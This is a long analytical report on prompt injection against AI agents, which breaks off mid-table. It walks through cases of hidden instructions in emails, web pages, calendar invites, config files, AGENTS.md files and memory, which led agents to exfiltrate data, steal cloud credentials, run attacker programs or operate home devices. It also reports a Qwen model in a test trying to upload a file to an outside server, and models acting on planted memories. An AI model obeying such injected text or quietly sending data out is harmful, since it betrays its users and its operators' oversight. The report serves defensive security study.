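An attacker can also write out the full instruction but make it depend on an event that may never happen while anyone is watching. Suppose an email tells the shop's assistant to act only when a supplier writes in about new bank details. If staff try the email on a test copy of the assistant, it will write an ordinary reply because the condition hasn't been met. Someone who reads the email closely will learn more, since the condition suggests payment fraud.

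Few of the conditions that researchers have found on web pages are so helpful. The ones that Khodayari and colleagues counted require only that the reader be an AI system, which gives no clue to what the injection's author wants that system to do. They appear in 987 of the 4,093 data-protection injections and in 471 of the injections with no clear purpose.

When a website shows its payload only to AI agents, the rule for who sees it is in the server's settings, not in the text. An analyst who gets a clean page can't tell whether the owner has removed the payload or is still serving it to other visitors.

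A payload can also stay dormant inside the application. ZombieAgent, a flaw that The Hacker News listed alongside Reprompt, let an attacker plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. Those instructions could take effect in a later conversation unrelated to the document they came from. Delay can make the attack fail, because the payload must still be in the model's context when the trigger condition arises. But if the condition never arises, a responder has no behaviour to examine.

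### The same text can serve several purposes

Two people can write the same payload for opposite reasons. In the web survey, 598 injections on 18 hosts are honeypots, which are instructions for an AI reader to contact an outside address or otherwise reveal itself. Khodayari and colleagues class them as defensive, since a site owner can use them to catch unwanted bots. An attacker who wanted a list of agents that follow injected instructions would write the same thing. The site owner and the attacker differ in what they do with the resulting list, and that doesn't appear on the page.

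At the shop, the equivalent would be an email asking the assistant to mention a particular flower in its reply. The sender might be a customer who suspects that nobody reads the mail, a student trying something from a forum, a security researcher, or a thief who will send a different request tomorrow. In each case, the shop has lost nothing so far and can see only a slightly odd reply.

An investigation can also look like an attack. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that researchers recorded more than 2,600 attempts by unknown AI agents to get information from Amap, Alibaba's mapping service, between 28 September and 8 October 2026. To learn more, the researchers added invisible text to a website. The text described a messaging service where agents could ask for help and made false claims about what the service had done for others. When agents wrote in, the researchers asked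 about their assignments, technical environment and operating instructions. One agent said it was checking map information, then declined to give more details on security grounds. Tencent, whose cloud hosted the agents, attributed the activity to tests of outside models.

The hidden text is a borderline case of prompt injection because it invited agents to write rather than ordering them to. Still, an analyst who didn't know who wrote it would find concealment, false claims and an attempt to draw agents into conversation, and could reasonably but mistakenly suspect an attacker.

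### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

In December 2026 a payload's author publicly explained it, which rarely happens. At the start of the month, a developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX reported a problem with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, which manages cloud services through typed commands. After about an hour of normal use, his queries to the computing, database, billing and identity services began to fail, while one route to file storage kept working. Some of the failed calls returned 7,153 bytes of English text with instructions for the AI agent making the calls. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) gives the fullest account in English.

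The text was written as if it came from an "analysis proxy" that needed the client to identify itself. It contained instructions for the agent to collect several kinds of information and send them to a given address. The developer noted that his queries required none of this information. The table lists the requested information with possible uses, inferred from the kind of data. Nobody has reported any of these uses.

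| Information requested | Possible use against abuse | Other possible use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer login name and the email address on the user's code changes | Linking suspicious accounts to one person | Identifying the developer or sending a convincing scam |
| Public IP address and, where relevant, cloud provider, region and machine | Recognising traffic from the same source | Finding systems to attack, or customers of a rival cloud |
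| The agent's name and model, from environment variables and configuration files | Learning which agents make heavy use of the service | Choosing a payload that suits the model |
| Address of the project's code repository | Seeing what the calls are for | Learning about unreleased work |
| The agent's task, instructions, limits and permitted tools | Telling a legitimate job from an attack | Working out what a hijacked agent could do |

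The developer checked whether something on his own Mac had inserted the text. He repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate, the cryptographic proof of who runs it. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, and his Mac had no extra certificate that would have let someone intercept and rewrite the traffic.

He then sent requests with curl, a general-purpose program for fetching data. The strange response came back as long as the request included the exact string that the official tool uses to identify itself. *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that changing the version number or system architecture in that string made the instructions disappear. According to The Hacker News, he got ordinary errors instead, but IT之家 reports normal responses.

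These checks were careful, but they came from one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that the responses were its own, which removed the main doubt. In a statement on 2 December, the company said that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered a security policy, which blocked the requests and returned the prompt. It said the purpose was to study suspicious automated behaviour and recognise malicious attacks more accurately, and that it would use the information only for security. It promised to take such countermeasures in future only if it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop using prompts for them.

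The company blamed a high rate of requests, but that part of its explanation doesn't quite fit, because the developer got the prompt from a single request with the right identifying string. His earlier hour of heavy use may have gotten his account or network address flagged, but neither he nor the company has established this.

The case documents an attempt to collect information, but no known loss. The developer supplied none of it and never contacted the address. No public evidence shows that another user's agent did either, and the company has not said whether it received any data.

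The company's explanation is plausible. The request didn't cover passwords or access keys, which an ordinary thief would want, although a cloud provider has less need of keys to its own service. The misleading presentation counts less against the company because someone abusing the service would be unlikely to answer an honest question. Alibaba Cloud's documentation page *AI Mode* describes a setting that marks calls as coming from an AI agent so that the company's services can tell them from manual ones. An abuser could leave the setting off, so the company might well want another way to detect agents. But detecting an agent doesn't require the user's email address or the agent's instructions, so the explanation accounts less well for the amount of information requested.

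Even if the statement is true, it covers only what the company meant to do. An employee with different intentions, a thief who broke into the database or a government with a legal demand could use the same records for something else. The company could also change its policy later. Some of the harm wouldn't depend on later use. If a developer had promised a client to keep a project confidential, that promise would be broken as soon as the agent sent off the repository's address and its own instructions.

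The injected text instructed the agent to look for its own name and model in environment variables and configuration files, where developers often keep access keys. A careless agent could have sent more than the text requested or Alibaba Cloud wanted.

### Does the application's behaviour reveal the goal?

A hijacked application's actions are often better evidence of the attacker's goal than the payload, since the attacker can lie or leave things out when writing it. If the shop's assistant sends eleven refunds of £200 to the same card, the responder can be fairly sure that somebody wanted the money. The card may belong to a go-between, and the attacker may have been testing the method before a larger theft, but the shop has lost £2,200 either way.

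A responder can infer something about the attacker's goal from a completed payment, because the payment itself delivers the gain. But much of what an application does under an attacker's control only prepares for a later step. When the assistant opens a customer's record, the attacker might be planning to copy it, choose a believable amount for a fraudulent refund, or find out where a particular person lives. The assistant also opens records all day for legitimate reasons. If it then emails the record to a stranger, the responder knows that data was exfiltrated, but not whether the recipient wants to sell it, blackmail someone or prove a point.

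An instruction saved in an assistant's memory reveals even less about the attacker's goal. Saving it does no immediate damage, and the text may only tell the assistant to watch for further instructions. Deleting mail has an obvious effect, but the attacker may want either to destroy the mail or to remove traces of a theft that the responder hasn't noticed yet.

Stopping an attack early makes its goal harder to establish. If the shop stops the assistant after the first suspicious lookup, it may prevent a theft, but it won't see the step that would have shown whether theft was the goal.

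The objection also assumes that there was an attacker. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported a case that did not involve prompt injection but left its staff in much the same position as someone responding to an injection. According to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, Cohere had asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead inspected its host computer and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions.

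Cohere had the logs, the destination and the model's written reasoning, in which the model had indicated that it would not send the data. It still could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang said, "It's really hard to assign intention or motivation." IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports other researchers' suggestion that the model could have learned to save files to Alibaba's servers by default, if its training environments routinely stored files there. Some critics also thought Cohere had steered the model by supplying the start of a network command. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without that help, and published its records.

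The shop's responder has 300 unexplained lookups and no hostile email, which is less evidence than Cohere had. Someone may have sent a payload and had the assistant delete it afterwards, or the model may have misread a request to check some old orders. The responder can learn from the log which customers' records the assistant opened and whether it sent any of them out, and the shop may have to decide whom to warn from that alone.

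## How can tools and data be turned to damage nobody planned for?

The shop may never learn who sent a hostile email or why, but it can work out the assistant's reachable harm, meaning the damage the assistant could do if hijacked. A list of the assistant's tools is only a start, because the result of one tool call can become the input of the next. Damage often comes from a sequence of calls, but owners tend to approve tools one at a time.

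### Why combinations matter more than the number of tools

The mail assistant's lookup tool adds a customer's record to the text the model reads, and its mail tool sends text to an address. If the assistant had only the lookup tool and nobody saw its output, a hijacker would gain nothing from a lookup. If it had only the mail tool, it could send spam but not the customer database, because it would have no records to copy. With both tools, it can look up a record, paste it into a message and send it to a stranger. The assistant makes each of those calls dozens of times a day in its normal work.

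This can be written down compactly. Let *P* be the assistant's permissions and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on the calls it makes. The sequences open to a hijacker are

$$S(P)=\{(a_1,\dots,a_n) : P \text{ allows each } a_i \text{ after } a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}\}$$

and the reachable harm is all the damage those sequences could do. If the shop adds a second set of permissions *Q*, then

$$S(P\cup Q)\supseteq S(P)\cup S(Q)$$

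Combining two sets of tools allows every sequence of actions that either set allowed before, plus every sequence that mixes the two. A review of each tool by itself will miss the mixed sequences, such as looking up a record and then mailing it.

The harm a new tool adds depends on which tools the assistant already has. With only a refund tool, an attacker who hijacks the assistant has to guess order numbers and amounts, and a refund that matches no order looks odd in the accounts. If the assistant also has an order lookup tool, it can find real orders and refund the exact price. A weather tool is mostly harmless, but it could send out a customer's address, because whatever the model enters as the place name goes to somebody else's server. The attacker would still need some way to read what the server received.

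Limits on the calls also reduce the possible damage. If the lookup tool returns one record at a time and the application stops after 50 calls per email, one hostile email can expose at most 49 records, since the last call has to send them. The attacker can write again, but exposing 20,000 records would take more than 400 emails.

The definition includes the word "after" because some tool calls change what later ones can do. A hijacked agent may find a password or edit the file that lists its own tools. After that, the permissions its designer wrote down no longer describe what it can do.

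This damage doesn't depend on how well the model resists an attack. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes flaws in which agent software accepted forged tool calls as if the model had made them. In several of the attacks the model never ran, so its training and system prompt made no difference. The damage was still limited to what each agent could already do, so attackers gained nothing from an agent with no sensitive tools.

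### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the best-known rule about combining capabilities, which is that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could leak data. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that cause the agent to send the private data out.

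One product can supply all three. Willison's example is a connector that links language models to GitHub, the code-hosting service. It could read private code and public issues, which anyone can file. It could also open pull requests (proposed changes to a project) where outsiders might see them. He was more worried about users who combine separate tools themselves, because no single vendor can then fix the problem. He also listed fourteen earlier cases in commercial products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT's Operator agent in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave.

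The rule has since appeared in corporate security advice. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warn against giving one agent the same three capabilities.

The shop's assistant has all three, so the rule correctly identifies it as a danger to customer records. But Willison wrote the rule about theft, and other harms have different requirements. Every attack in the table starts with untrusted content.

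| Harm at the shop | Private data needed? | Way out needed? | What else the attack needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of customer records | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Scam mail to customers | Their addresses | Yes | Customers who trust the shop's name |
| Refund fraud | No, though real orders help | No | The refund tool |
| An emptied inbox | No | No | Permission to delete mail |
| A biased summary of an offer | No | No | Someone who relies on the summary |
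| A large computing bill | No | No | A costly task with no limit |

Removing the shop's mail tool would break the trifecta, but the shop could still lose £100,000 a day in refunds. An agent that passes Willison's test may still be able to delete a lot of data or pay out a lot of money, although any agent that fails it does need attention. The AWS and SANS guidance deals with deletion separately, through backups that the agent's credentials can't reach.

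### Ways out that designers overlooked

Designers also have to recognise the ways data can leave a system, which is harder than the rule suggests. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, files and chats that the employee can open. In June 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, published an attack on it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

The attacker sent an employee an email, which the employee didn't have to open. The attacker had filled it with passages on common office topics, so if the employee later asked Copilot about the rules on leave, for example, Copilot's search would pick up the email along with genuine company documents. Instructions in the email made Copilot write the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, its request carried the information to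 the attacker.

Microsoft had anticipated much of this. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, Copilot stripped outside links from its answers, and the page loaded images only from approved addresses. Aim Labs worded the email as if it were meant for a human reader and wrote the link in a less common format that the link filter missed. The image request then went through an approved Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address, although the designers had assumed that traffic to an approved address would stay there.

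The attack used Copilot's permission to read the employee's documents and its ability to display images, so a review of its messaging tools would have found nothing wrong. Aim Labs demonstrated the theft but reported no real victims. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

Google Calendar provided a simpler way to get data out. The Hacker News reported in January 2026 that the security company Miggo had sent a target an invitation with injected instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the target asked Gemini, Google's assistant, a question such as whether they had meetings on Tuesday. To answer, Gemini read the day's events, including the invitation. It then wrote a summary of the target's private meetings into the description of a new event and gave the target a harmless reply.

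Gemini had permission to read private meetings and to create events. The attack used both permissions to copy information from those meetings into a new event, which the attacker could see under many companies' calendar settings. The design relied on Google Calendar's privacy controls to keep the meetings private, and those controls worked normally throughout. Miggo demonstrated the flaw and Google fixed it, with no reported victims.

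The same report quotes the security company Praetorian, whose researchers got assistants to reveal their system prompts by having them write the encoded text into form fields. Praetorian concluded that data may leak through any field, log, database entry or file an assistant can write to, however tightly the chat window is locked down. However, the attacker, or someone working for them, must be able to read what the assistant writes there. At the shop, an internal log would be fairly safe, but an order note that the customer sees online could leak data as well as an email could.

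An assistant can sometimes leak data it already has in a single tool call. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models a made-up customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation and asked them to prepare a product offer. A written policy set out which details the model could pass on. A memo from an untrusted source said the offer needed more of them, giving a reason such as compliance. A model that obeyed the memo would make the same tool call the user wanted, but with a few more fields filled in.

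Five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models did this in 60 of 120 sessions. A quarter of the sessions used the weakest policy, so a fairer figure is perhaps 40 violations in the 90 sessions where the policy explicitly restricted the data. Under the strictest policy, the DeepSeek models leaked nothing and the Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. The customer profiles were synthetic, and the researchers recorded the models' proposed tool calls but did not execute them. Each condition had only a few dozen sessions, which is too few to estimate the rates precisely.

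Most systems have the gap Dong and colleagues point to, though. Permissions usually control which tools an agent may call, but not what it may put in the call. The shop's assistant needs to write to couriers and to know what customers have complained about, and its permissions don't stop it from telling a courier about a customer's complaint.

### Lights, shutters and a boiler

A calendar invitation can also trigger tools that control physical devices. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used invitations to attack Gemini when it was connected to a user's other Google services, including Google Home, which controls household devices. In their demonstrations, Gemini turned off the lights, opened the shutters and switched on the boiler in a flat.

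The user first asked Gemini about upcoming events, which brought the payload into the conversation. The payload contained instructions to operate the devices only when the user typed something ordinary, such as "thanks". The delay helped the attack get past a safeguard against tool calls made while Gemini was handling outside content, because Gemini appeared to be responding to the user by the time the shutters moved.

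Gemini treated a command in the user's conversation as a command from the user, and operated the devices with its normal permission, which the user had granted for convenience. The team told Google in February 2025, before publishing, and Google added protections. Google said that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws, so the household harm, too, has only been shown in a demonstration.

The size of that harm depends on facts Gemini doesn't have. Open shutters are a nuisance when someone is home, but they could attract a burglar when the flat is empty. Turning off the lights is more dangerous when somebody is on the stairs and could fall. A designer who lists the effects of a "turn off the lights" tool will probably write only that the lights go off, which leaves out most of the risk. Similarly, the loss from deleting a file depends on whether another copy exists, but a backup can't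 undo an injury.

The researchers used the same kind of invitation to delete calendar events, work out the user's location and start a video call, among other things. The sender didn't need a new weakness for each action, because the connected services made them all possible.

### Permissions an agent inherits from its host

An agent can also have permissions that its list of tools doesn't show, because they belong to the computer or account it runs under. On 8 October 2026, the security company Zenity published an attack called AgentCorruption on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service AWS customers use to run their agents. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) describes the attack step by step.

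The attack started with an agent open to the public, such as a customer-support chatbot, that had a tool for fetching web addresses. An AWS customer might add such a tool to let the agent consult an outside knowledge base. The attacker instead prompted the agent to fetch the internal address of the metadata service. This service gives software on a cloud machine temporary credentials for its role, which is a named set of permissions in the customer's AWS account. The machine didn't block the request, so the agent fetched the credentials and gave them to the attacker.

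The default role gave access to much more than that one agent. Zenity's researchers could use the role's credentials to run other agents in the same account and region, read their conversations, and obtain stored passwords and access keys. They could also download those agents' packaged software and read its source code. An attacker with the credentials no longer had to work through a model, because ordinary software could use them directly.

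The damage was limited to one customer's account, although a headline about every agent in a region could make it sound wider. The damage could still be severe, because a company might run its public chatbot in the same account as an internal agent for finance or personnel.

Unit 42 also examined the roles that AgentCore's starter toolkit created automatically. It found that they granted privileges across the whole account, which let one agent take over the others, and named the problem "Agent God Mode". In its view, the toolkit's defaults favoured easy deployment over least privilege (giving a program only the access its current task needs). The design had relied on two assumptions that look reasonable separately: that a tool for fetching web pages would do only that, and that a broad default role would help customers get started.

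Zenity demonstrated the attack, and Spcnet.it reports no sign that anyone had used it against real customers. Zenity told AWS about the problem on 25 December 2025. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that AWS had changed the way AgentCore hands out credentials by February 2026, but that the excessive permissions remained until at least September. The change to credentials made theft through a simple web request much harder. AWS later made stolen credentials less useful by removing the default role's power to run other agents, read their private conversations and open stored secrets freely. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* adds that AWS's documentation now describes the automatically created roles as meant for development and testing, which is little help to customers who put one into service before the note appeared.

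Given this case, the shop may need to put database deletion back on its list of harms, even though the assistant has no tool for it. Suppose the shop's web developer set up the assistant to run under an administrator's account to get it working, and later added a tool for fetching web pages. If that tool could reach the account's credentials, an attacker could steal them and delete the database directly. The shop has to check the account as well as the tools before ruling out deletion.

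AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions (Observer, *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want*, 2026). He expects many jobs to need fewer. AWS would enforce this limit by having each database or service check the employee's rights itself (Help Net Security, *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated*, 2026). This would have prevented much of what AgentCorruption made possible.

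Limiting an agent to its user's permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which Copilot read only documents that the employee was entitled to open. Employers grant permissions on the assumption that employees will use judgement about where to send things, but the agent inherits only the permissions. At the shop, the staff member who clears the inbox may look up any of the 20,000 customers, so an assistant limited to that person's rights could still leak every customer's details.

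### Files that change what an agent may do

Coding assistants often have permission to edit files, and some of those files control the assistant. Kiro, an AWS program in which an agent writes and runs code, had a settings file that listed external tools and the command to start each one. Kiro could edit this file without asking, and when the file changed, Kiro reloaded it and ran the commands with the developer's privileges.

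The Hacker News' *AWS Kiro Flaw Let a Poisoned Web Page Rewrite Its Config* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Intezer combined these two features. They hid a payload in tiny white text on a page of technical documentation. When a developer asked Kiro to summarise the page, Kiro mistook the hidden text for a setup task. It added a new tool to its configuration file, with a start command that launched the researchers' program, and reloaded the file. The attack worked within one or two tries.

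Kiro's safety depended on a person approving anything risky, but the developer here approved only opening a web page. Kiro sometimes showed a warning that the settings had changed, yet it loaded the new settings whichever button the developer pressed. In effect, being allowed to write files let Kiro run any program.

The designers had been warned when Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed much the same attack on the day Kiro was released in July 2025. AWS responded with an approval step, but only in a supervised mode that wasn't the default. Intezer's program only reported the computer's details to the researchers' own machine, and AWS has since patched the flaw.

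A similar attack has turned up on a customer's computer. Developers often put a file called AGENTS.md in a project folder to give coding agents standing instructions. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a hostile one aimed at Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nobody knows how the file got there. It looked like a long, dull set of engineering guidelines, but it was meant to make Codex install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the attack before that happened.

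Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in folders it trusts, and it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there. Websites can save files to that folder without the user's approval. Operating systems make the user confirm before they run a downloaded program, but they treat AGENTS.md as plain text. The rules for folders, downloads and programs all worked as intended, but none covered a text file that an agent follows as instructions.

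In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in over 90% of attempts. It first changed its own settings for the whole computer, so every later session ran the command too, whichever project the user opened. A developer who deleted the file and the package would still have the altered settings.

Forever then wrote a comparable file for Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude was harder to fool, but in about half the tests it saved a setting that sent its requests to a server the researchers controlled. Each request carried the user's login token, which the researchers could use to take over the account without running any code. The file presented the change as routine company configuration, and at some companies such a change would be routine.

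### A poisoned release of Amazon Q

An attacker who gets a payload into the assistant's own software doesn't have to wait for the assistant to read a page that contains it. In July 2025, somebody added code to Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, and Amazon released the altered version, 1.84.0, through the official marketplace. According to PointGuard AI's *Clean to Factory State*, the payload directed the assistant to delete the user's files and configuration and to destroy cloud resources.

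Amazon's security bulletin, AWS-2025-015, traced the intrusion to a GitHub access token with too broad a scope in the system that built the extension. The intruder used the token to add the code to the public project, and the release process picked it up automatically. Developers who installed the extension assumed that an official release contained only what Amazon had written, and Amazon assumed the same about the project when it published the release. The payload would then have relied on the permissions developers had given Amazon Q to run commands on their machines and use their cloud accounts.

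*Amazon Q*, by mrdecentralize, reports that the extension had more than 964,000 installations and that the exposure lasted seven days. Presumably fewer people received version 1.84.0. Amazon found that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running, so no customer's system changed. Amazon withdrew the version and released a clean one.

The attack reached real users, but Amazon says it harmed none of them. The defences deserve little credit, since the payload failed because of a defect in the attacker's code. A person claiming responsibility told the news site 404 Media that the defect was deliberate and meant as a warning about Amazon's security. That may be true, but someone might also say it after making an embarrassing mistake. If the payload had run, the developers would have lost their files.

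### Payloads that copy themselves

The Amazon Q payload could reach many people only because Amazon distributed it, whereas a worm uses each victim to spread to others. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes a worm for AI mail assistants called Morris II, named after the one that disrupted the early internet in 1988.

The assistants in the Morris II study stored incoming emails and searched them for relevant passages when drafting replies. A hostile email was stored with the rest, and its payload contained instructions to include personal data from the context in the reply and to repeat the payload itself. When a search retrieved that email, the reply carried both the data and the payload to the next person, whose assistant stored them in turn. Greshake's 2023 mock assistant had looked up the user's contacts and emailed them the payload, whereas Morris II could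 spread through replies that the assistant was going to send anyway.

The design depended on old mail being only reference material and on replies going to people entitled to see their contents. The worm used the assistant's permissions to store, search and answer mail. The team tested it on assistants built for the purpose, using models that are now long out of date, so the study is good evidence for the mechanism but doesn't show how current products would behave.

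Whether such a worm would get far depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose a hijacked assistant sends the payload to *n* people, a share *v* of them have an assistant that reads their mail and can send its own, and the payload works on a share *s* of those assistants. On average, one hijacked assistant then produces

$$R = n \times v \times s$$

new ones, and the worm keeps growing only while *R* stays above 1. The shop can write to 20,000 customers. If 1% of them have a suitable assistant and the payload works 5% of the time, the shop infects ten. A customer with 300 contacts would, at the same rates, infect 0.15 of an assistant on average, so the outbreak would soon fade.

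These rates are invented, but they show why the shop matters more than an ordinary inbox. If half of those contacts had assistants that read and answered mail, each infected customer would infect 7.5 others, with no improvement to the payload.

### How stored memory carries an attack into later sessions

Many assistants save short notes during a conversation so that users don't have to repeat their preferences. When a later conversation starts or a relevant subject comes up, the application adds the saved text to the model's input. If that text came from an attacker's email, the attacker's words reappear in a conversation unrelated to the email, where they look like something the assistant already knows.

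The technique is called memory poisoning. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia explains that the attacker may plant an instruction or a false fact, which the assistant may act on weeks later. A false fact is harder to find. Somebody checking the memory would probably question "Always approve refunds to this customer" because it reads like an order. A note that the customer returned three parcels in March could produce the same refunds, but it looks like an ordinary record, and the checker would have to compare it with the order history to discover that it was false.

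A designer who adds memory usually assumes that the notes come from the user or reflect the user's wishes, but an attacker can use the permission to save notes to plant false ones. Kasabji says that most examples so far come from security researchers and that attackers don't yet use the technique widely. How often models accept planted memories is a separate question from how much damage those memories do once accepted.

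In the AgentCorruption demonstration, Zenity's researchers altered an agent's long-term memory so that it forwarded future conversations to them, even after they lost their original access. Replacing the stolen credentials would have locked the researchers out of the account but left the forwarding in place.

Memory also makes the trifecta a weaker test, because an attacker can combine the three capabilities across sessions. Suppose the shop divides the assistant's work to avoid the trifecta. In the morning, the assistant reads mail from strangers but can't access records or send anything. In the afternoon, it looks up customers and writes to them but reads no new mail. Each session passes the test. But if both sessions share one memory, a stranger can use a morning email to plant instructions there for the afternoon, when the assistant can both read records and send them.

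Two agents that share a folder, a database or a calendar have the same problem, even if neither has a dedicated memory. Large companies will find these connections hard to trace. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that such companies will have agents running across several clouds and suppliers, and that the industry hasn't fully solved how to govern them together.

The shop's assistant has no long-term memory, but someone will probably suggest eventually that it remember regular customers so they don't have to repeat their delivery instructions. This is a sensible suggestion, and the shop would have no reason to see it as a security decision, but it would also give anyone who writes to the shop a chance to leave text that the assistant will read while serving someone else.

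## Are models more likely to carry out some goals than others?

An attack's chance of success can depend on what the attacker asks for. Permissions limit what a hijacked application can do, and the model's training affects which of those actions it will take. Suppose one attacker emails the shop's assistant telling it to send customer records to a stranger, and another politely asks for a £150 refund on a real order. The assistant has the tools for both, but a model that refuses to send the records may well grant the refund.

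Developers train models to refuse harmful requests from anyone and to ignore even harmless instructions in tool results. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses in a model so that the company can train the model to resist attacks. The training must also preserve the model's ability to do legitimate work.

A model can improve at resisting injections without improving at refusing harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. If an injection gets such a model to treat an attacker's request as the user's, the model may be less likely than others to refuse it.

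### How AgentDojo scores an attack

AgentDojo, a test environment from 2024, is a good example of how researchers measure this. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel-booking service and a team chat (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). Each of its over 900 tests pairs a user task with an injected task. For example, the user might ask the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, while one of the emails asks it to send the calendar to an outside server. AgentDojo puts the injected text where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email.

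When the agent finishes a task in AgentDojo, a short program checks the final state of the simulated system, for example whether an email went out or money moved. An agent that announces a transfer but never makes it doesn't count as hijacked. AgentDojo also gives the agent each injected task as an ordinary user request to see whether it can do the task. This matters for comparing goals because an agent that never steals the calendar may be unable to.

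Hofer and colleagues used 80 pairs to test an automated attacker that rewrote its payload after seeing how the agent responded. The attacker succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in about 5% against GPT-5.

AgentDojo, like any benchmark with a fixed list of injected tasks, can't measure goals that aren't on its list. Some goals would also be hard to detect by checking the final state of the shop's mailbox and accounts. A biased summary of a supplier's offer, for example, would leave both unchanged.

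Researchers have also studied some goals much more than others. In 30 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, the attacker's goal is to make a system do or say the wrong thing. The goal is to extract confidential data in four papers and to make the system unavailable in two. A shop owner worried mainly about customer records therefore has much less research to draw on than one worried about bad output.

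### Goals close to the user's task

The clearest evidence that the goal matters comes from *Hidden in Memory*, a study of false memories. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted notes in the long-term memory of AI assistants, such as a claim that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. They then tested whether six models would act on such notes in a later session. Each model worked in a simulated environment with the note already in its context, and half the tasks were related to the planted goal.

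For goals that required the agent to do something, the six models' rates work out to 546 successes in 1,200 cases. The models did what the attacker wanted in 473 of the 600 cases with a related task, but in only 73 of the 600 with an unrelated one. The table also gives results for notes meant to change what an assistant says, such as a false preference for a brand.

| Model | Action, related task | Action, unrelated task | Conversation, related topic | Conversation, unrelated topic |
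| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 14% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 13% | 54% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 6% | 69% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 17% | 83% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82% | 12% | 78% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 11% | 85% | 6% |

Pulipaka and colleagues call the main cause "contextual assimilation". A planted note works best when it resembles something the model needs for the task, such as a user's preference or a step in a company's procedure. If the user asks the model to export a report, uploading it to the address in the note looks like part of the job, so the model can do what the attacker wants and still appear to satisfy the user. An upload has no obvious place in a reply to someone who wants help with a recipe.

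But some of the gap is probably due to a lack of opportunity. A conversation about recipes produces no exported files, so the model has nothing to upload. The results therefore don't show that GPT-5.5 recognised and rejected 87% of the attacks with an unrelated task.

Closeness also affects whether the note reaches the model at all. In a separate test, a program retrieved the memories that seemed relevant to each new request. For the action goals, it retrieved the planted note 94–98% of the time when the request was related and 13–18% of the time when it was not.

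The kind of goal also affected how easily an attacker could plant a note. Commercial manipulation and sabotage of the user's work were among the easiest goals to plant. Data exfiltration was harder, which suggests models treat some requests as more suspicious than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of the notes about conversation but only 6.5% of those about actions, and it often refused explicitly. But Sonnet was much less cautious when an action note was already in its context, and acted on it in 60% of the related tasks.

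These percentages don't apply directly to the shop, because a saved memory looks like something the user said, and a model has less reason to distrust it than a stranger's email. But the explanation also applies to email. The assistant's job is to answer customers and grant refunds, and a fraudulent refund request is very close to that job.

### Nine families of goals

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compared goals more directly. The researchers used AgentDojo's simulated services to test 896 cases, about 100 for each of nine families of harmful goals. Each case had two versions with the same goal, document and environment but different wording. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model made the tool call they had assigned to the goal and the call ran.

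Across seven models, instructions to act later in the conversation succeeded in 16.5% of cases on average, compared with 2.4% for instructions to act immediately. The results by goal below are for the delayed instructions.

| Model | Overall success | Goal families it acted on | Highest reported rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4.20 | 34.2% | All nine | 64% for resource abuse, 47% for access bypass, 37% for mass phishing and 36% for financial fraud |
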